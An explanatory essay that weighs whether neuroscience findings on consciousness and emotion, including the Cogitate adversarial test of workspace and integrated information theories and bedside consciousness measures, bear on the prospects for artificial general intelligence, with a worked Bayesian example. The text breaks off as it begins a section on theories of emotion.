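# Whether neuroscience results about consciousness or emotion bear on the prospects for artificial general intelligence

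## What the question asks and what would count as an answer

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do the broad range of cognitive work people can. Human-level intelligence has been a goal of AI research since the Dartmouth conference of 1956, and predictions of its arrival have drawn objections for almost as long. Some of those objections come from neuroscience. Neuroscientists still disagree about what makes a brain state conscious and what an emotion is. Many people take this disagreement as a sign that a machine able to match a human mind is decades away, or that nobody will ever build one.

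In conversation, people tend to state the argument in one sentence: "We do not even understand emotion, so AGI must be far off." That sentence contains at least four claims.

1. Scientists do not understand how brains produce emotion.
2. They will not understand it soon.
3. A system without emotion could not do the full range of human cognitive work.
4. Engineers cannot build emotion into a system until scientists understand it in brains.

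The conclusion follows only if all of these premises hold. Neuroscientists have direct evidence on how much they understand and how fast they are learning. But brain data alone cannot settle whether a machine would need emotion, or whether engineers could succeed without a theory of emotion, because those questions are about machines.

Neuroscientists openly acknowledge the limits of their field. When the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre, a neuroscience institute in London, asked researchers whether anyone would ever understand the brain, Megha Sehgal of the University of California, Los Angeles, answered that neuroscientists barely understand how a single neuron computes, and that she did not expect them to understand the whole brain in her lifetime. In Stanford Medicine's *Can we get along?*, the neuroscientist Bill Newsome wondered whether a science that relies on outside observation can ever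 fully explain something people know only through their own experience.

Neuroscientists' remarks about AI consciousness are often not forecasts of whether AGI can be built. Cashin-Garbutt and Kim (2023) asked ten neuroscientists the question in their title, *Will artificial general intelligence one day be conscious?* Andrew King of Oxford replied that people need to understand more of what happens in the human brain before they can ask such things, but the question already assumed that AGI exists. Ilana Witten of Princeton considered intelligence and consciousness separately, and thought an AI might equal human intelligence, though perhaps not human flexibility, without having our kind of consciousness.

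### Consciousness, emotion, feeling and valence

The question is difficult partly because the word "consciousness" has several different meanings. The philosopher Ned Block (1995) called it a "mongrel concept" in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*. Two of its meanings matter for AGI.

Phenomenal consciousness is subjective experience. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is "something it is like" to be in it, a phrase from Thomas Nagel's 1974 essay on bats. A standard example is the way a toothache hurts, as distinct from the nerve activity and what the sufferer does about it. Block admitted that he could not define phenomenal consciousness without circularity, and that anyone can only point to it.

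Access consciousness concerns what a system can do with information. For example, a driver who notices that the fuel gauge is low can use that information in reasoning (she infers that she should stop), in controlling her actions (she takes the next exit) and in speech (she tells her passenger why). Block gave speech the least weight of the three because he did not want to rule out access consciousness in chimpanzees.

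The two usually occur together, which is why people confuse them, but Block described cases in which one occurs without the other. In the first, someone deep in conversation realises at noon that a pneumatic drill has been hammering outside the window for some time. On Block's reading, she was experiencing the noise all along but gained access to it only at noon. For the reverse case, Block started from blindsight, a condition in which people with damage to the visual cortex report seeing nothing in part of their visual field, yet guess well above chance what is there when an experimenter prompts them to guess. He imagined a "superblindsighter" who needs no prompting. The knowledge that there is an X on the left simply comes to him, and he can reason from it and act on it without any visual experience of the X. Block knew of no real patient like this and claimed only that the case is conceivable.

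He argued that people observe the obvious and considerable effects of access on what a creature can do, and then mistakenly credit them to phenomenal consciousness. He compared this to the Florentine experimenters of the seventeenth century, who used one word for both heat and temperature. They found source A hotter than source B when they tested by melting paraffin, but the reverse when they tested by melting ice.

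The same confusion arises easily with AGI. *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) concludes that AGI will require consciousness, because an agent in unfamiliar circumstances has to take in its surroundings and remember what it has observed. The conclusion is reasonable given its definition of consciousness as awareness of nearby stimuli and the use of that information in later decisions. That is close to access consciousness, and a robot vacuum cleaner has a little of it. A reader who remembers only that AGI requires consciousness will probably think of felt experience, such as the pain of a toothache.

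"Emotion" is also ambiguous. An emotional state is a coordinated change in brain, body and behaviour in response to something that matters to the organism, whether or not the organism feels it. A feeling is the conscious experience of such a state. Suppose a hiker mistakes a curved stick on the path for a snake. Her legs stop, her heart speeds up and her attention locks onto the stick. These changes make up the emotional state, and the fear she is aware of, perhaps a moment later, is the feeling. The neurologist Antonio Damasio and the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux both insist on this distinction but use different terms for it. Damasio uses "emotion" for the bodily response. LeDoux prefers to keep words like "fear" for the conscious experience, and calls the machinery that makes an animal freeze defensive circuits. So someone who says "we do not understand emotion" may mean the freezing or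 the fear, and the fear, being an experience, raises every difficulty of phenomenal consciousness.

Valence is how good or bad a state or event is for a system, as the system registers it. A rat that falls ill after drinking sweetened water will later refuse it. The valence of the taste has changed from good to bad, and the rat's behaviour shows this whatever the rat may feel. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses "sentience" for experience that has valence, such as pleasure or suffering. Valence is the broader notion, since a system could register that something is bad for it without experiencing anything.

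### What people mean by AGI

The most mathematical definition comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. In words, as *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* has it, intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals across a wide range of environments. The formula turns this into a score:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and the sum runs over all computable environments that meet a limit on total reward. V is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment. K is the environment's complexity, measured as the length of the shortest program that generates it, and simpler environments count for more. Nobody can compute K exactly, so the score is a definition but not yet a test. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still uses it, formally defining progress in AI as a rise in this score.

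Legg and Hutter expected readers to object that they had left out consciousness and emotion. They answered that such properties matter to their aim only if they measurably affect performance in some well-defined environment, in which case the score already includes that effect. They thought creativity probably has such an effect and emotion possibly does. Their formula also includes reward, which is closely related to valence. They compared reward to the pain of touching something hot.

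Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind give a more practical definition in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*. They compared nine earlier definitions and defined levels of AGI by performance and breadth. A "Competent AGI" does at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. They state that AGI doesn't require consciousness or sentience, since those concern how a system works inside and the definition concerns what it can do. They also say it doesn't require brain-like processes.

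*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores AI models on ten equally weighted broad abilities drawn from the psychology of human intelligence testing, including reasoning, working memory and speed. Consciousness and emotion are not among them. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, its current model at the time, scored 57%. The widest gap was in storing new long-term memories, where both models scored zero.

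A later DeepMind taxonomy, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to the subject. It lists ten faculties and includes emotion among the finer-grained abilities, as something to express in tone of voice or to reason about in other people. It describes conscious thought as critical to human problem solving, but proposes evaluating the quality of a system's thoughts. It also cites one of the earliest definitions of AGI, from a book edited by Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin, which required "a reasonable degree of self-understanding". This may be as close as mainstream definitions come to requiring an inner life, but a system could show self-understanding by accurately predicting where it will make mistakes.

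None of these definitions requires conscious experience, and critics mostly object to them on other grounds. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects that human cognition is not really general, and that the term "cognitive tasks" leaves out physical ones such as walking.

Consciousness could still matter to AGI. If AGI means a system that does certain work, then "AGI needs consciousness" is the factual claim that nothing without experience could do that work, and it might be true. One could instead include experience in the definition, much as the philosopher John Searle's "strong AI" means a computer that literally has a mind. "AGI needs consciousness" would then be true by definition, but it would have no bearing on when a machine will be able to run a laboratory or a company.

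### Possibility, timing and route

"Prospects" covers whether AGI is possible, how soon it may come, and what kind of design might produce it. A finding can bear on one of these without bearing on the others.

A finding would count against the possibility of artificial general intelligence only if it showed that people do something no machine can. Legg and Hutter describe one such finding, a proof that buildable machines cannot exceed some limit on their intelligence score Υ and that humans do exceed it. Humans would then have some element that no computation reproduces, "perhaps consciousness". Nobody has shown anything like this. Researchers' inability to explain consciousness is much weaker evidence, because many things people cannot explain turn out to be ordinary.

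Most of the argument is about timing. Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, argued in 2011 that human-level AI would not arrive by 2045. *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, a summary by AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, sets out his case in steps. Hardware is not enough, so someone must also produce the software. The software could come from a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, from some way of duplicating brains, or from building an equivalent from scratch. Understanding of the brain is unlikely to be good enough by 2045. Because any of the three routes could produce the software, slow neuroscience delays AGI only if the other routes are slow too. Allen's conclusion is only about a date, and it would still be correct if AGI arrived in 2060.

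Findings about the route to AGI can even be encouraging. If researchers worked out how an emotional state lets an animal learn from one bad experience what would otherwise take a hundred, engineers might copy the mechanism and bring AGI closer. Morris and colleagues similarly leave physical tasks out of their definition of AGI but grant that some paths to it may require a body for learning about the world.

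### When a finding counts as evidence

A finding supports a hypothesis if it is more probable when the hypothesis is true than when it is false, and counts against the hypothesis if it is less probable. Even a striking finding has no bearing if it is equally probable either way. The size of the effect depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the finding if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Multiplying the prior odds of the hypothesis by this ratio gives the new odds.

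In chess, ignorance about the brain had no bearing on whether a computer could beat the world champion. In 1990 nobody could explain how a grandmaster's brain settles on a move. That would have been a reason to doubt that a computer would win by 2000 if programmers had been waiting for the explanation. But they were relying on search, on computing enormous numbers of possible continuations, so the ignorance was about equally probable whether the machine was going to win or lose. IBM's Deep Blue won in 1997. General intelligence may not be like chess in this respect, and that is what people disagree about when they argue from brains to AGI.

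### The three linking premises

A linking premise is the extra claim that gets an argument from a finding about brains to a conclusion about AI. Three of them carry most of the traffic:

- General intelligence requires consciousness.
- General intelligence requires emotion.
- People must understand a capacity in brains before they can build it.

Anyone who claims that general intelligence requires consciousness or emotion has to say which sense of those words they mean. It is close to a truism that general intelligence requires access consciousness, since a system that cannot use its information cannot do much. Whether it also requires phenomenal consciousness, or subjective experience, is a serious and disputed question. *Is Phenomenal Consciousness Necessary for AGI?* (2026) sorts the positions into a dissociation view, on which general intelligence and experience can exist without each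 other, and an association view, on which experience is indispensable to the flexibility or understanding that human intelligence shows. Claims about emotion vary even more, since a person might mean that AGI needs valence, full emotional states, or feelings.

Paul Allen and Mark Greaves defended something like the premise about understanding with a comparison to birds, quoted in Khanna and Khanna's *Reaching the Singularity*. They argued that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy would not be enough to simulate its flight, because one would also need to know how the parts work together. That seems right about simulating a bird. The forum post *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain* is even more pessimistic about neuroscience. It doubts that anyone will fully understand the simplest worm's nervous system in the foreseeable future, but denies that this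 makes brain-inspired AGI hard. The two sides could agree on every fact about neurons and still disagree about AGI, because they disagree about the premise.

The premises also support the conclusion only in combination. Even if general intelligence requires consciousness and nobody understands consciousness, AGI could still arrive on schedule, because the right design might produce consciousness without anyone planning it. Evolution presumably produced it without understanding it. The argument for delay therefore needs the further premise that builders must understand consciousness first. Alternatively, one could argue that consciousness depends on being alive, but that claim would rule out AGI on ordinary computers altogether and needs its own defence.

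### A worked example

Suppose someone puts the chance of AGI by a certain date at 0.6, then learns of a discouraging finding about the brain. If the premise linking the finding to AGI is true, the chance falls to 0.2. If the premise is false, the chance stays at 0.6.

Cutting the probability from 0.6 to 0.2 lowers the odds from 1.5 to 0.25. Granted the premise, the finding must therefore be six times as probable in a world where AGI misses the date as in one where AGI meets it. Few single results in any science provide such strong evidence about a question so remote from the experiment.

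Now let b be the person's credence in the premise, the probability they give to its being true. The new chance is the average of the two cases, weighted by b:

0.2b + 0.6(1 − b) = 0.6 − 0.4b

Two people can read the same study, accept all of it, and still reach very different estimates. Someone who gives the premise a 10% chance ends up at 0.56, barely below the starting point, while someone who gives it a 90% chance ends up at 0.24.

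A stronger finding does little to help the doubter, as the right-hand column shows. The finding there is as strong as it can be, and if we grant the premise, it rules out AGI by the date.

| Credence in the premise (b) | Finding cuts the chance to 0.2 if the premise is true | Finding cuts it to 0 if the premise is true |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 0.06 |

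At b = 0.1, the strongest possible finding lowers the chance by only another 0.02, whereas raising b from 0.1 to 0.9 lowers it by 0.32. At least for findings of this strength, the chance depends mostly on credence in the premise. A weak finding has little effect at any b. One that would cut the chance only to 0.55 if the premise were true still leaves it at about 0.56 when b = 0.9.

When an argument depends on two premises, b is the probability that both are true. Someone might think there is a 50% chance that AGI needs emotion and, if it does, a 50% chance that builders must understand emotion first. Their b is then 0.25, and their forecast falls from 0.6 to 0.5.

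The example makes two simplifications. The first is that it starts from 0.6 whether or not the premise is true, which real people are unlikely to do. Anyone who thinks AGI must wait for a science of consciousness has probably lowered their forecast already, because the lack of such a science has long been known. Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth (2025), in *Consciousness science*, cite a 1902 article in *Science* urging biologists to take up the problem, and observe that some papers of that period read almost as though they were written today. Suppose the chance starts at 0.3 if the premise is true and 0.6 if it is false, with b at 0.5. The overall forecast is then 0.45, and a finding with the same six-to-one ratio lowers it to about 0.33. That is a fall of 0.12, compared with 0.20 in the simpler calculation. Counting the lack of a science of consciousness twice, once in the starting forecast and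 again as a discovery, would exaggerate the effect.

The example also holds b fixed, although some findings should change it. A study showing that people who lose their emotional reactions also lose the ability to plan would be some evidence that general intelligence requires emotion. If that result were twice as likely when the premise is true as when it is false, a b of 0.1 would rise to about 0.18, and the forecast would drop to 0.53 instead of 0.56. The fact that scientists don't yet understand emotion is not evidence that AGI needs it, because they would be just as puzzled today if machines could do without it.

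## What neuroscience has found about consciousness

In 1990 the molecular biologist Francis Crick and the neuroscientist Christof Koch called on scientists to look for the neural correlates of consciousness. A neural correlate is brain activity that regularly accompanies a mental state, whether or not it explains that state. This approach let researchers start work without first agreeing on what experience is. They could record volunteers' brain activity, ask them what they had seen, and look for patterns.

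### Comparing seen and unseen images

Many of these experiments use the contrastive method. An experimenter flashes a word on a screen for a few hundredths of a second and immediately covers it with a jumble of shapes. If the timing is right, a volunteer will see the word on about half the trials and miss it on the others. The screen shows the same thing every time, so any consistent difference in brain activity between the two kinds of trial should be related to seeing the word.

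Some experiments suggest that awareness often arrives abruptly. When people look for two targets in a rapid stream of items, they often miss the second if it comes soon after the first. Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige (2026) note in their review of the field, *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, that people tend either to see the second target or to miss it entirely, with few cases in between.

In binocular rivalry, each eye sees a different picture, and most people see the two alternate every few seconds, though neither picture changes. In a lecture at the Collège de France, the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene (2026) reviewed recordings that Nikos Logothetis made from monkeys during rivalry. About 20% of neurons in the earliest visual areas followed what the animal perceived, compared with 40% in intermediate areas and 90% in the late visual areas of the temporal lobe.

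The contrastive method has a serious confound. A volunteer who sees the word also prepares to report it, holds it in memory, and perhaps feels pleased to have caught it, while one who misses it does none of this. Brain activity that seems to correlate with seeing the word may therefore correlate with reporting it instead.

To get around this, some researchers infer what a person or animal perceives from involuntary signs. If each eye sees stripes drifting in a different direction, both eyes make small reflex movements that follow whichever stripes the viewer currently perceives. Frässle and colleagues (2014) used reflexes of this kind in people and concluded that frontal brain activity reflected introspection and action but not perception. Kapoor and colleagues (2022), however, recorded from monkeys' prefrontal cortex, the region behind the forehead, and found individual neurons that switched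 on and off with the perceived direction, although the animals reported nothing.

Dehaene takes this result as proof that prefrontal activity reflects more than decision and report. It does show that the region carries information about what the animal perceives. But a monkey can notice that the stripes have changed without being asked, and Block has objected that removing the report from an experiment does not stop the subject from thinking.

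Blindsight is the standard example of processing without reported experience. In 1974 the psychologist Lawrence Weiskrantz and colleagues described a patient, D.B., who had lost much of the left half of his visual field after surgeons removed part of his right visual cortex. When the researchers pressed him to guess, he could still point to spots of light in the blind area and tell a horizontal line from a vertical one, and he was surprised by his scores.

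The philosopher Ian Phillips has argued that such patients do have visual experience, but that it is faint and degraded and they are reluctant to call it seeing. Even if D.B. had no visual experience, as is usually thought, he was not a superblindsighter, because he needed someone to prompt him.

### Four theories

There are more than 200 approaches to explaining consciousness, according to a review cited in *Consciousness science*. Four recur in the experimental literature, and all four focus on the cortex, although some researchers place the core of consciousness in the upper brainstem.

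**Global neuronal workspace theory** starts from the observation that most of what a brain does is unconscious. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in a commentary on language-model research, write that recognising a face, parsing a sentence and keeping one's balance can all happen automatically. At any moment, though, a small part of the brain's information becomes available throughout the brain, so that a person can talk about it, hold it in mind and combine it with other thoughts. Workspace theorists identify consciousness with this availability. They think it begins with an "ignition", a sudden burst of activity in a network of neurons with long-range connections, which then broadcasts the information. The theory's distinctive prediction is that consciously seeing an image sets off a burst in the prefrontal cortex that carries information about that image.

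**Recurrent processing theory**, developed by the neuroscientist Victor Lamme, requires much less. Signals from the eyes first sweep forward through the visual areas. The theory holds that this sweep is unconscious and that experience arises when later areas send signals back to earlier ones. This can happen entirely within sensory cortex, so the theory predicts that people experience things they have no access to and cannot report. In the famous "invisible gorilla" test, many people who are counting basketball passes fail to notice someone in a gorilla suit walking through the game. According to *Reappraising intuitions about consciousness*, theorists of this kind say that viewers may see the gorilla but fail to remember it. A workspace theorist would say that they never consciously saw it. Both accounts predict that viewers will deny having seen a gorilla, so their reports can't show which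 account is right.

**Higher-order theories** hold that a mental state is conscious only if the person is aware of being in it. As *Reflective analysis on empirical theories in consciousness* explains, this requires two levels, with one state representing the red light and a higher one representing that the person is seeing it. These theories predict that damage to the higher level could impair people's awareness, or their sense of how well they are seeing, without making them worse at telling red from green. Blindsight looks somewhat like this, since information about the light guides the patient's guess even though the patient has no sense of seeing it.

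**Integrated information theory**, proposed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, starts from experience and works toward the physical system, unlike the other three theories. Tononi begins with features he thinks every experience has, such as being unified and specific, and asks what a physical system would need in order to have them. He concludes that its parts must affect one another in a way that no division into separate pieces can capture. A quantity called Φ (phi) measures this integration. According to the theory, the cerebellum seems to contribute little to consciousness, despite having about four times as many neurons as the cortex, because its modules hardly interact. The back of the cortex should have high Φ because of its dense grid of local connections.

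Nobody can currently compute Φ for anything as complex as a human brain, so experimenters have to test less direct consequences of the theory. One unusual consequence is that connections matter even when the neurons they link are silent. *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot* (2026) describes a test of this at the blind spot, where the optic nerve leaves the eye and there are no light receptors. If the theory is right, differences in connectivity there should distort how people experience space, even without neural activity.

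### The Cogitate experiment

Researchers have seldom tested these theories against each other. *Consciousness science* cites a survey in which only 7% of experiments tested more than one theory, and only 15% challenged a theory. In 2018 a group of researchers met in Seattle and proposed an adversarial collaboration, in which rival theorists agree in advance on an experiment and on which results would count against each theory.

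The project, Cogitate, tested workspace theory against integrated information theory. ARC-COGITATE's *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, the team's own history of the project, lists Dehaene as the proponent of workspace theory and Tononi, Melanie Boly and Koch as the proponents of integrated information theory. Researchers committed to neither theory collected and analysed the data. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues published the results in *Nature* as *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (2025).

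The study had 256 participants. The team scanned 120 of them with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which locates activity well but tracks it slowly, because it measures changes in blood oxygen. Another 102 underwent magnetoencephalography (MEG), which detects the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head and tracks activity with much better timing. The remaining 34 were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes inside their skulls for medical reasons. These electrodes record activity precisely in both place and time, but only where surgeons have put them. For fMRI and MEG, the team used a third of the data to refine its methods and reported results from the other two thirds.

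All participants did the same task, watching a series of faces, objects, letters and letter-like symbols, each shown for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. In some blocks they looked for two rare targets, a particular face and a particular object, and the letters and symbols were irrelevant. Other blocks reversed these roles. The most important comparisons used irrelevant images, which participants had no reason to report.

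Cogitate tested whether activity in the brain region each theory links to consciousness matched what people were seeing and how long they saw it. All the images were easy to see, so the study did not compare seen with unseen images.

| Question | Workspace theory | Integrated information theory |
|---|---|---|
| Where does the brain hold what a person sees? | **Prediction:** prefrontal cortex carries it. **Result:** partly confirmed. | **Prediction:** posterior cortex carries it, and prefrontal cortex adds nothing. **Result:** confirmed. |
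| What happens while the image stays on? | **Prediction:** prefrontal bursts when it appears and when it disappears. **Result:** only the burst at the start. | **Prediction:** posterior activity lasts as long as the image. **Result:** passed, with gaps. |
| Which areas coordinate their activity? | **Prediction:** brief coordination between prefrontal and visual areas. **Result:** absent on the main planned measure, present on an exploratory one. | **Prediction:** sustained synchrony within posterior cortex. **Result:** failed. |

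To find out what information each region held, the team trained a program to tell from the recordings what a participant was looking at. With data from the implanted electrodes, the program distinguished faces from objects with more than 95% accuracy from posterior cortex and about 70% from prefrontal cortex, compared with 50% for guessing. The prefrontal signal was brief, but it appeared even when faces and objects were irrelevant to the task, as workspace theory predicts.

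The theory did worse on finer details. The program could use activity in posterior cortex to identify which way a face was turned, but it could not do so with prefrontal activity recorded by implanted electrodes or fMRI. MEG picked up a faint prefrontal signal, which may have leaked in from elsewhere in the brain. The team also found no prefrontal trace of which particular face or object a person was seeing. If the workspace broadcasts everything a person is conscious of, these details should have appeared in prefrontal cortex.

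The missing burst at the end was a larger problem for workspace theory. A person's experience changes when the picture gives way to a blank screen, so the theory predicts that the workspace will update then, producing a second burst of activity. None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed both bursts. Insensitive equipment probably doesn't explain this, since more than 100 of those electrodes responded when the image appeared, and the same analysis found paired bursts in visual areas.

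The results only narrowly supported integrated information theory's prediction about duration. Only 25 of 657 posterior electrodes tracked how long the image lasted. Of 53 face-selective electrodes, eight kept responding for as long as the face was visible. Information about which way the face was turned faded after about half a second, even when the face was still visible.

The theory's proponents had predicted that early and late visual areas would stay synchronised in fast "gamma" rhythms for as long as the experience lasted. The team found only brief synchrony at slower frequencies, and the brain's initial response to the image explained most of it. Ferrante and colleagues considered this result the most direct challenge to the theory.

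### How each side replied

Tononi's side read the results as support for its central claim, that the back of the cortex is enough for consciousness and prefrontal broadcasting is unnecessary. The experiment cannot establish that, because every participant also had an active prefrontal cortex. Tononi's side offered two possible explanations for the missing synchrony: only 12 electrodes lay in the earliest visual areas, compared with 472 in prefrontal cortex, and they might have predicted the wrong frequency range. The shortage of electrodes is a fair complaint, but changing the frequency range after seeing the results would need a new experiment to support it.

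Dehaene emphasised the initial prefrontal burst, which lasted about 0.2 seconds and occurred even for irrelevant images. Workspace theorists, unlike their rivals, had predicted this burst. He was less impressed by the rivals' successful predictions, arguing that any physiologist would expect visual areas to respond while an image is visible, because visual neurons also respond selectively under general anaesthesia. Nobody had tested the mathematics of Φ.

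Dehaene had two explanations for his own theory's failures. Prefrontal neurons that represent different things are mixed together, so an electrode that averages over tens of thousands of them may miss details such as a face's orientation. The burst at the end may have been missing because participants stopped thinking about each picture before it disappeared. This second explanation is plausible, but Dehaene had accepted the prediction in advance and offered the explanation only after the prediction failed.

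Workspace theorists have since formally adopted the change. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) sets out a follow-up in monkeys and mice, for which the theory predicts a burst at the end only if the animal is aware that the image has gone. This is probably a better statement of the theory, but it is harder to test because experimenters would need to know when an animal is aware of a blank screen.

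Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that they tested where and when each theory's mechanism should appear in the brain, and that the central ideas are difficult to test directly. So theorists can usually move the workspace, or the region of highest Φ, and keep the rest of the theory.

In 1998 Koch bet the philosopher David Chalmers a crate of fine wine that science would locate the seat of consciousness in the brain within 25 years. *Inside the Big Bet on Consciousness* (Nautilus, 2025) recounts how he conceded on a stage in New York, where the Cogitate team was presenting its findings, and handed Chalmers a bottle of Madeira. A few months later, more than 100 researchers signed an open letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. The Nautilus writer considered that charge unwarranted but also criticized how the theory's supporters defended it.

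### Other adversarial tests

Progress since then has been slow. According to *Methodological issues in consciousness research*, Cogitate was the only project in its funding programme to have published results by September 2025. Each project takes years, is expensive, and covers only a few theories, so nobody could run one for every pair of theories.

Another of them, INTREPID, compares integrated information theory with two theories that say the brain works by making predictions, and it includes the blind-spot test. Corcoran, Haun and colleagues (2025), in *Integrated information and predictive processing theories of consciousness*, set out where the three theories agree and differ. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* (2025), another INTREPID paper, points out that in projects like this, an experiment designed around one theory often forces the others to add assumptions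 before they predict anything. Their supporters then have little confidence in those predictions and little at stake if they fail.

The animal study may be more informative because it intervenes in the brain. Gibbons and colleagues plan to disturb the prefrontal cortex with electrical stimulation in monkeys and to silence it with light in mice. Integrated information theory predicts that recordings from the back of the cortex will still reveal what the animal is looking at, while workspace theory predicts that the disturbance will change the information in the parietal cortex. The February 2026 protocol contains no results.

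Even a clear result would be compatible with several theories. The failed predictions about the prefrontal cortex also count against the higher-order theories in which that region supplies the content of experience, and recurrent processing theory shares the successful predictions about posterior regions. Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige conclude that an adversarial test refutes a type of prediction rather than a theory.

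### Detecting consciousness at the bedside

Doctors need to know whether an unresponsive patient is conscious, whichever theory turns out to be right. Here researchers have done considerably better.

Casali and colleagues (2013) introduced the perturbational complexity index (PCI), which measures the complexity of the brain's response to a brief disturbance.

1. A coil held against the head sends a magnetic pulse into the cortex, and electrodes on the scalp record what follows.
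2. Software estimates which parts of the cortex responded and when. It fills in a table with a row for each location and a column for each moment, putting a 1 wherever the response is statistically significant and a 0 everywhere else.
3. A compression algorithm, similar to those that shrink computer files, counts the distinct patterns in the table.
4. The researchers divide that count by roughly the number they would expect in a random table with the same proportion of 1s.

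The formula is

PCI = c · log₂(L) / (L · H)

where c is the number of distinct patterns and L is the number of entries in the table. H is the entropy, which equals −p log₂(p) − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) when p is the proportion of 1s. The result runs from 0 to about 1.

In dreamless sleep, the pulse produces either a small local response or one large, uniform wave. Both compress well, so PCI is low. When a person is awake, the pulse sets off different activity in different places at different times, so the table is hard to compress and PCI is high.

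Casarotto and colleagues (2016) looked for a cut-off using 150 people whose state they could establish: 102 healthy volunteers and 48 patients with brain injuries who were conscious and able to communicate. The researchers counted people as conscious if they could report an experience at the time or afterwards, as people often can after dreaming or after the anaesthetic ketamine. A cut-off of 0.31 separated conscious from unconscious states perfectly, but the researchers chose it using the same people, so this is weaker evidence than the same result in a new group would be.

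The researchers then applied PCI to new patients. Among 38 in a minimally conscious state, who show slight or inconsistent signs of awareness, 36 scored above the cut-off, a sensitivity of 94.7%. Nine of 43 patients in a vegetative state, who open their eyes but show no sign of awareness, also scored above it. Those nine may have been conscious, or PCI may have misclassified them. They could not report whether they were conscious, so nobody knows the test's false-alarm rate in the patients who most need it.

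PCI's success does little to distinguish integrated information theory from workspace theories, because workspace theorists also expect a conscious brain to respond in a widespread and varied way. People sometimes count the success as evidence for integrated information theory because PCI grew out of it, but PCI does not calculate Φ, the theory's own measure of consciousness.

Other researchers ask patients to imagine doing something. Owen and colleagues (2006) asked a 23-year-old woman in a vegetative state to imagine playing tennis and then walking through her home. Each request produced the same pattern of brain activity as in healthy volunteers. Monti and colleagues (2010) tried the method with 54 patients, and five could change their brain activity on request. One of them correctly answered five of six yes-or-no questions by imagining tennis for one answer and his home for the other.

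In the largest study, Bodien and colleagues (2024) used fMRI, scalp electrodes, or both to test 241 patients who showed no visible response to commands. The brain activity of 60 patients (25%) showed that they were following the commands. They did so over several minutes, which takes attention, memory and an understanding of language. This is strong evidence of access consciousness, and most people would infer that these patients also have experiences.

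A negative result is much weaker evidence. The same study included 112 patients who visibly responded to commands, and the tests detected a response in only 43 of them (38%). Some of the others may have been asleep or tired, or may have found the task too hard.

Covert responses also help predict recovery. Claassen and colleagues (2019) used scalp electrodes to test 104 patients with recent brain injuries and found covert responses in 16. A year later, 7 of those 16 (44%) could manage on their own for at least eight hours a day, compared with 12 of 84 patients (14%) without such responses.

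### The hard problem and the claim of an impasse

With the right equipment, researchers can often tell from brain activity whether someone is conscious and roughly what they are looking at, but nobody can explain why that activity comes with any experience at all. In 1995 Chalmers called this the hard problem, in contrast to the "easy" problems of explaining how a brain tells things apart, combines information and produces reports. The easy problems may take a century to solve, but scientists know what a solution would look like.

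The hard problem would remain even if workspace theory passed every test. The theory would explain how information about a toothache reaches the systems for speech and planning, so that the sufferer complains and calls a dentist, but not why the toothache hurts. Tononi tries to avoid the problem by starting from experience and identifying it with a certain kind of physical structure. Sceptics still ask why anyone should accept that identification.

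Some researchers think the problem rests on a mistake. Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige argue that no measurement could establish that experience and access had separated, and that the field has not justified a sharp division between the two. If they are right, there may be less to explain than Chalmers thinks. The experiments do not settle this, because they all depend at some point on what people can report. Even the cut-off for PCI was set using data from people who could say whether they had been conscious.

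In *Revisiting the neural correlates of consciousness* (The Transmitter, 2026), the philosopher Francis Fallon and the psychologist Michael Pitts, one of the leaders of Cogitate, argue that the search for correlates has reached an impasse. Others blame shifting definitions, imprecise measurements, or the difficulty of studying something subjective from outside. Fallon and Pitts suspect that the problem is the common-sense assumption that waking life is a continuous stream of conscious experience, when experience may be much more uneven.

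How to interpret the Cogitate results depends on how long people were conscious of each picture. The team assumed that people experienced a picture for as long as it stayed on the screen, and on that assumption sustained activity in the visual areas seems to match experience well. If people were conscious of the picture only for a moment, Dehaene's brief prefrontal burst may match it better. To decide between these interpretations, researchers would need to know when a person is conscious of something in plain view, but asking her would draw her attention to it.

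## What neuroscience has found about emotion

Researchers who study emotion can measure more than what people report. When a rat hears a tone it has learned to associate with a shock, it freezes and its blood pressure rises, and an experimenter can record both along with the activity of its neurons. Using such measurements, neuroscientists have traced some emotional reactions from the ear to the muscles. But they still don't agree on a definition of emotion, so two laboratories can accept the same recording and disagree about whether it shows an emotion.

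### Four accounts

Suppose a woman alone at home at night hears a crash downstairs. She freezes, her heart pounds and she feels afraid. The four main accounts of what has happened make different predictions about her brain.

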